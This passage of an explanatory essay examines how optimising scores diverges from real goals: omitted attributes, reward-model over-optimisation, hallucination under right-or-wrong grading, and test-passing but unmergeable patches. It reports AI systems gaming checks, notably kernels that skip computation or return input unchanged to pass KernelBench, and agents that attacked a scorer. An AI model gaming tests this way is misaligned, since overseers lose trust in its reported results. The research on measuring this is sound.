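| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At first the agent has slack (unused budget), so it can raise x from 0.2 to 0.8 without reducing y, and the true value rises from 1.79 to 2.68. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks. At x = 0.8, a small transfer from y to x loses about twice as much value as it gains. Transferring the last 0.01 of y loses 0.2 in value and gains only 0.01. The score rises in every row, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress.

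The best split of the budget is 0.5 each, which gives a value of 2.83. The agent never reaches that value, but its final value of 2.00 is still better than the 1.79 it started with. If the agent had started from x = y = 0.3, where the value is 2.19, full optimisation would have left the user worse off. Whether optimisation harms the user therefore depends on the starting point as well as on what the score leaves out.

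### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot, their term for any AI agent, is given an objective that depends on only some of these attributes. Each attribute has a minimum, and what is possible is limited, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. The robot increases its objective as far as it can, and nothing apart from that objective connects its behaviour to the person's preferences.

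Under these assumptions, if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. If one were still slightly above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its objective. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final. This is why the example ends at y = 0 rather than y = 0.01. The robot lowers y only because it has no other way left to raise x.

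Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state need not be bad. They give separate conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and pushing the world far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. In the x and y example, y cannot go below zero, so the value never drops below 2.00 once the budget is full. A company could lose much more if the omitted attribute were the survival of its only customer database.

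Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, which reaches this limit and gives a value of 16. If the system optimises revenue and engagement quality equally, overall value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, optimisation eventually caused a net loss for every pair of attributes they used as the objective.

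One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Another is to revise the objective regularly so that it rewards whatever currently brings the most value per unit of resources. At x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, a little more y is worth twice as much as a little more x, so the designer should start scoring y. This method is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and the world changes slowly enough for people to react.

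Even an agent that sees every objective may not balance them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, a simple game in which they built up two stocks, adding at most 10 units per step across both. Each stock had diminishing returns, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. The models saw all of these rewards at each of 100 steps. In this game and similar ones, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then drifted into patterns such as maximising one objective while neglecting another. Both models are old and the experiment did not involve training, so it gives only modest evidence that listing an objective isn't always enough to keep a model from neglecting it.

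### Where real training departs from the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot never stops optimising, but developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Many training methods also restrict how far a model can move from its starting point. Training may therefore end in the middle rows of the table, where y is still above zero.

The robot also has no habits of its own, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with many. If a habit neither raises nor lowers the score, training does not systematically remove it. The habit may still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce many behaviours.

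The fixed limit is the least realistic assumption for AI development as a whole. A more capable model can do the same work with less effort. If it needs half the effort, the budget in the example effectively doubles to 2. The agent can then raise x to 1.8 with y still at 0.2, which gives a true value of 3.58. Scored and unscored qualities can also improve together because they depend on the same skills, though finding out how often they do requires evidence rather than theory.

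The theorem about minimum values assumes that more of a scored attribute always improves the objective, which isn't true of pass/fail scores. Once a patch passes every test, making it less readable can't raise its score.

These differences make the theorem a poor predictor of any particular training run. Its central mechanism still applies when an agent works under a tight time limit, a token cap or a penalty for each second, because these rules create a budget even if the model's abilities are growing.

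### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Competition for a budget is one of several ways a score can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is related to ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. When a score equals the goal plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected result is:

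expected gain in the goal = gain in the score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

If the goal and the error in the score have equal variance, a candidate who scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average on the goal. Likewise, when a company submits many variants to Chatbot Arena and picks the one with the highest rating, that rating tends to overstate the variant's quality. Choosing a higher score can still give a better expected outcome, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

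Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the score was a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the x and y example, more x meant more value until the budget ran out at x = 0.8, and less value after that. Most cases in which raising a score under a tight budget reduces another property belong in this category.

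In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills can raise marks on two tests and weaken the relationship between them. Similarly, if careful programmers tend to write more comments, the number of comments is some evidence of code quality, but rewarding comments may increase their number without improving the code.

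In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The insurance clerks in Kerr's article did something similar when they overpaid to avoid complaints. An AI agent that tampers with its scorer would be a clearer case of adversarial Goodhart than a model that picks up a bad habit in training.

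### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-measured cases of over-optimisation come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when training pushes the predicted reward too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to predict its labels.

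They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. As optimisation continued, the predicted reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score R:

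best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers differs from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives d ≈ 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

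Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping, halting the model sooner on the same curve without improving it, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the gap between the predicted and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because they were in its training data, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests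 that this is no longer a safe assumption for the strongest systems.

Later research found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's choices between answers are used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

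Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable improvement also depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes information in the data, and if it is too large, the model risks over-optimisation. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this law, when data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 35%.

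These experiments are good evidence that a true score can rise and then fall while its substitute keeps rising. They are weaker evidence about omitted properties, because the smaller reward models were imperfect copies of the gold model, and nobody had deliberately left anything out of them. They provide no evidence about qualities that the gold model misses.

### Three relations between a property and a score

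The practical question about any unscored property is whether having more of it raises an agent's score, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged.

All three can happen in the customer records example. Suppose an agent takes 40 seconds per attempt and passes 80% of the time. With the penalty of 0.001 per second, its average score is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. An evaluator then instructs it to export the table and keep a log, which raises the time to 90 seconds. If it still passes 80% of the time, these precautions lower its average score by 0.05, to 0.71. Without a time penalty, it would score 0.80 with or without them. Suppose the agent also checks its work before finishing and uses the export to redo any merges it got wrong. If this raises its pass rate to 90%, its average score with the time penalty is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, which is higher than the 0.76 it scored without the precautions.

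Training on the score should encourage the precautions when they raise it and discourage them when they lower it. An evaluator can find out which is true by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the precautions. Comparing past runs that included a precaution, such as an export, with runs that didn't could mislead. If the agent tends to make exports on difficult jobs, those runs will fail more often even if the exports help.

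The result can also change as the agent improves. In this example, the precautions increase the score only if they raise the pass rate by more than 5 percentage points. An agent that already passes 97% of the time can gain at most 3 points, so the same export that helped a weaker agent would lower its score. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with each new version.

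## Accuracy: what right-or-wrong grading teaches

Right-or-wrong grading, also called binary grading, gives a response 1 point if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both get 0, and a clean patch and a badly written one both get 1 if they pass the tests. Saying "I don't know" lowers the expected score compared with guessing, so training on the score discourages it. Writing clean code usually doesn't change the score, so training does little to encourage or discourage it.

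### Why a guess always beats "I don't know"

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

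A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining (declining to answer) earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under a binary grader, however unsure the model is. They define a binary grader as one that gives every response either 0 or 1, every abstention 0, and at least one response 1. The model doesn't know which response earns the point, but it assigns each one a probability of being right. At least one must be right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1, and if there are N possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/N. Guessing that answer therefore has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero.

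Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many benchmarks grade this way, so they examined ten that appeared on popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, the suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

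Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model could invent every answer, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error.

The survey covers only the most prominent tests on these leaderboards, and some others give credit for admitting ignorance. For example, one test of social bias includes a question about who probably planted a bomb. The text gives no way to know, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

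### Making an error cost something

Some human exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have done this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The size of the penalty determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering with confidence p is worth:

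p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner therefore sets:

L = t/(1 − t)

At 30% confidence, a guess is worth 0.3 under plain accuracy. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Confidence | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
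| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a guess at 30% confidence is worth an expected 0.3 points, and abstaining is worth 0.75.

A penalty also changes the behavior reinforced by GRPO, the training algorithm from the customer records example. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times without knowing the answer. It guesses correctly once, guesses wrong five times and abstains twice.

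| Attempt | Reward under accuracy | Advantage | Reward with penalty 3 | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 lucky guess | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.68 |
| 5 wrong guesses | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.76 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.07 |

Under accuracy grading, the six guesses have an average advantage of +0.13 and the abstentions average −0.38, so the model learns to guess more. With the penalty, the guesses average −0.36 and the abstentions +1.07, so it learns to abstain more. If none of the eight attempts had been right, all eight would have scored 0 under accuracy grading, and training on this group would not have changed the model.

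Penalties for errors are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they later named an "open rubric". The right penalty depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an overstated weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. When the penalty is stated, one model can do well under harsh and lenient rules alike by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, developers have to guess which rule to tune for, because a cautious model does well under a harsh rule and badly under a lenient one. Kalai and colleagues also want these instructions added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many accuracy scores that developers already compete on.

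### A consistency check on four models

The later version of this research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment on open rubrics. The team gave the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple check against hallucination, in which each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and said "I don't know" if they didn't.

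They scored the models with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then on questions that stated the rubric. Each table cell gives the result without the check, then with it. Each error rate is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Accuracy when told to guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
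| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.46 → 0.47 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because it discarded some right answers. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

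With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty, so most of the incentive comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also lets the models respond to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question announced the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still didn't respond enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them.

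The last column is weaker evidence for the check because it tests a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when the instructions are to guess, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Without any check, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess, so part of its deficit on the ordinary test came from unwillingness to guess rather than lack of knowledge.

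Willingness to guess can also reverse a ranking. On the plain questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of them. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher under any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

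This pair also shows that developers don't always put accuracy scores first. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its SimpleQA score, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) presents a similar comparison as a reason to prefer the newer model. The experiment shows what a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose. It involved no training, so it can't show how much accuracy scores have contributed to hallucinations in any released model. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that questions without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

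### Errors that begin in pretraining

Language models would produce falsehoods even if no benchmark rewarded guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even when every statement in the text is true.

Their argument compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the true training text and half are random errors, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid if it assigns the statement more than a certain probability. The theorem relates the two tasks:

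error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns high probability and how often such statements appear in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If both terms are negligible, a model that mislabels 10% of the statements will write false ones at least 20% of the time.

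The errors to expect from a model therefore depend on what it can learn to recognise. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can only memorise birthdays, which follow no pattern. For such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. Models seldom get national capitals wrong because the training text mentions each of them many times.

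A pretrained model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would imitate its training text poorly. Later stages of training can teach it to abstain when it is unsure, and several methods reduce hallucinations. But accuracy grading gives developers a reason to leave these methods out or weaken them. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

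### How current models do when errors cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and abstaining doesn't change it. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, which makes a guess worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

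The first results were poor. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Models reached similar positions in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's strong results to a low hallucination rate, and those of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

Scores have since risen. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 13 to 54.

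The most accurate model still does not have the best overall score. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its overall score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% incorrectly and gives no definite wrong answer to the remaining 10% or so. So when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer roughly two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon does so in only 11% of such cases. That rate and its score of 54 imply an accuracy of about 59%. It ranks first, despite being about nine points less accurate than Fable 5.1, because it makes far fewer errors.

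That 11% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct. A model can get a rate of zero just by always abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three overall, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Different models also led on accuracy and hallucination rate in spring 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

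Penalties for errors are becoming more common in other tests too. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which used a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. In the 2026 version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Harvey, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. But the open rubric, which states the penalty in the question, doesn't appear to have become standard practice on leading benchmarks. Artificial Analysis lists nearly 40 evaluations, and none of the short descriptions mentions telling the model the penalty for an error, though some of the evaluations may do so.

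### Patches that pass the tests

Binary grading of code has the opposite weakness, because any patch that passes the tests gets full credit, even if the project's maintainers would reject it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this in a small study. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

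Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting, style or typing problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These were rough estimates by METR's researchers, not the projects' developers.

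Submissions that failed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often as those that passed. Only four submissions passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that passing the tests is a poor indicator of good documentation and formatting.

In METR's larger 2026 study, four maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and it didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

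METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, because the maintainers had accepted 68% of these human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The finding that about half of the passing patches were unfit to merge already includes this adjustment.

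The difference looks larger when METR expresses it as the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate.

### What the maintainers objected to

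The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than matters of style such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards.

When a patch passes without fixing the bug, the tests have missed something they were supposed to catch, and more thorough tests would help. But they would still leave verbose code unscored, because the tests were never meant to measure verbosity.

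The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

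SWE-bench gives no points for readable code, yet code became more acceptable to maintainers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that test-based grading doesn't inevitably make code worse. Anthropic may have trained for code quality in other ways, or quality may have improved along with general skill.

Quality may still improve more slowly than test scores, as METR suggested in 2025. If companies train models mainly on tasks with automatic checks, the models may improve faster on those tasks than on work that is hard to check. The 2026 study offers some support, since test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. But that difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error.

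METR doesn't conclude from the gap that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, because better prompts or a round of comments might have fixed many of the quality problems. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. All the patches also came from a single harness, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

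Some of the study's conditions made the maintainers' task harder or less realistic. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the code. Other conditions favoured the AI patches, because METR deleted leftover debugging files from them and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The earlier study had found inadequate tests in all four passing submissions it reviewed.

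### Scoring whether a patch is fit to merge

At least one benchmark, FrontierCode, now tries to score what the maintainers were judging. It comes from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes each task as a real issue from an open-source project, scored with a combination of hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. The 2026 update, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks.

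A FrontierCode solution passes only if it meets every "blocker", a requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging. A messy patch can fail even if it works, which gives developers who want a high score a reason to improve code quality. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers helped build the benchmark and that each task took about 40 hours of work. It also claims 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, though Cognition made this comparison itself.

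## Speed and tool use: what agents learn when these are rewarded

Speed is much easier to score than whether a patch is fit to merge, because it takes little more than a timer.

### How time enters a score

In the customer records example, the rule subtracted 0.001 for every second. A benchmark can also set a time limit and fail any run that exceeds it. Under a limit of 120 seconds, run A (40 seconds) and run B (90 seconds) would both get full marks, so the export and the log would not lower run B's score. Under a limit of 60 seconds, run B would get 0. Limits on steps or tokens have the same effect. Benchmarks can likewise deduct points for each dollar spent or cap spending.

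KernelBench makes speed the purpose of the test. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, assembled 250 tasks in which a language model writes GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Each task comes with a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster one. The scorer runs both versions on five random inputs, compares their outputs, and times them over repeated trials. The metric is:

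fast_p = share of tasks whose kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference

Suppose a model writes kernels for ten tasks. Two give wrong outputs, three are correct but slower than PyTorch, four are 1.2 times as fast, and one is 3 times as fast. Then fast_0 is 80%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 10%. Correctness is a gate, a condition a run must meet before its other scores count, so a wrong kernel earns nothing, however fast it is. Speed beyond the threshold doesn't count, so the kernels that are 1.2 and 3 times as fast count equally toward fast_1. Memory use doesn't affect the score.

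A speed-up is the reference's running time divided by the new kernel's, so it depends on how fast both run. It is meaningless if the correctness check passes an incorrect kernel.

### Speed-ups that came from the test

In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and refine GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation, which came to light after a Twitter user examined some of the kernels. In a correction that the website Hackster printed above its original article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes in its checking code, and promised to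 revise the paper and its results.

The system kept a record of its optimised kernels and combined them in a final stage. A search that favours the fastest kernels will also favour one that skips the calculation, provided the checker passes it, so the system could end up with such a kernel without anyone training a model to cheat.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several versions of this. Some kernels hand the work to an existing library, and the model writes others but never calls them. Some kernels do nothing but can still pass, because the evaluation code reads the output from memory that may still hold the right answer. The KernelBench team changed both the tasks and the tests in response.

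Newer models have found other gaps. KernelBench originally tested kernels on inputs between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged if it had the same shape as the test data. No test input was negative, so the kernel passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times. If the other 99 kernels in a set of 100 only matched PyTorch's speed, this one would raise the geometric mean speed-up from 1 to 1.06.

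Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also made the PyTorch reference faster. Recent Nvidia chips have a fast mode for multiplying matrices, which PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with this mode off, so a kernel could look like a major improvement just by using it.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. It still had the best result of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026, and it beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. Most of the drop came from the faster reference rather than from catching cheating. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.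 The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where shortcuts are easier.

Models may still be able to write fast kernels despite these results. They had no chance to test and revise their code, and Zhang and colleagues expect feedback would help. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test in BF16, a number format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default. In that test, GPT-5.5's kernels for combined operations were 1.63 times as fast as the reference.

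Some cheats still passed the stricter tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, then reviewed by hand the six that both models flagged. Four were cheats, and all four disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated the kernels again.

Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory use, which KernelBench leaves out. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash in production. But many kernels used less memory, because merging several operations into one avoids storing intermediate results. GPT-5.5 saved memory on 82% of single operations and 36% of full model architectures. Optimizing for speed therefore had no uniform effect on memory, though the researchers tested finished models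 and couldn't observe what training on speed alone would do.

Other benchmarks use more demanding references. *FastKernels* (2026) measures speed against the kernels in leading software for running AI models. SOL-ExecBench (2026) scores kernels against the chip's theoretical limits, so slow reference software can't inflate the score.

### A company with a speed target

A company can turn a measure of speed into a score for its staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a "2×" goal in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month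 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. It is less clear how much of the doubling came from AI. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised output by about 46%. This estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

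Human review didn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The usual quality measures barely moved. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although according to a footnote it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

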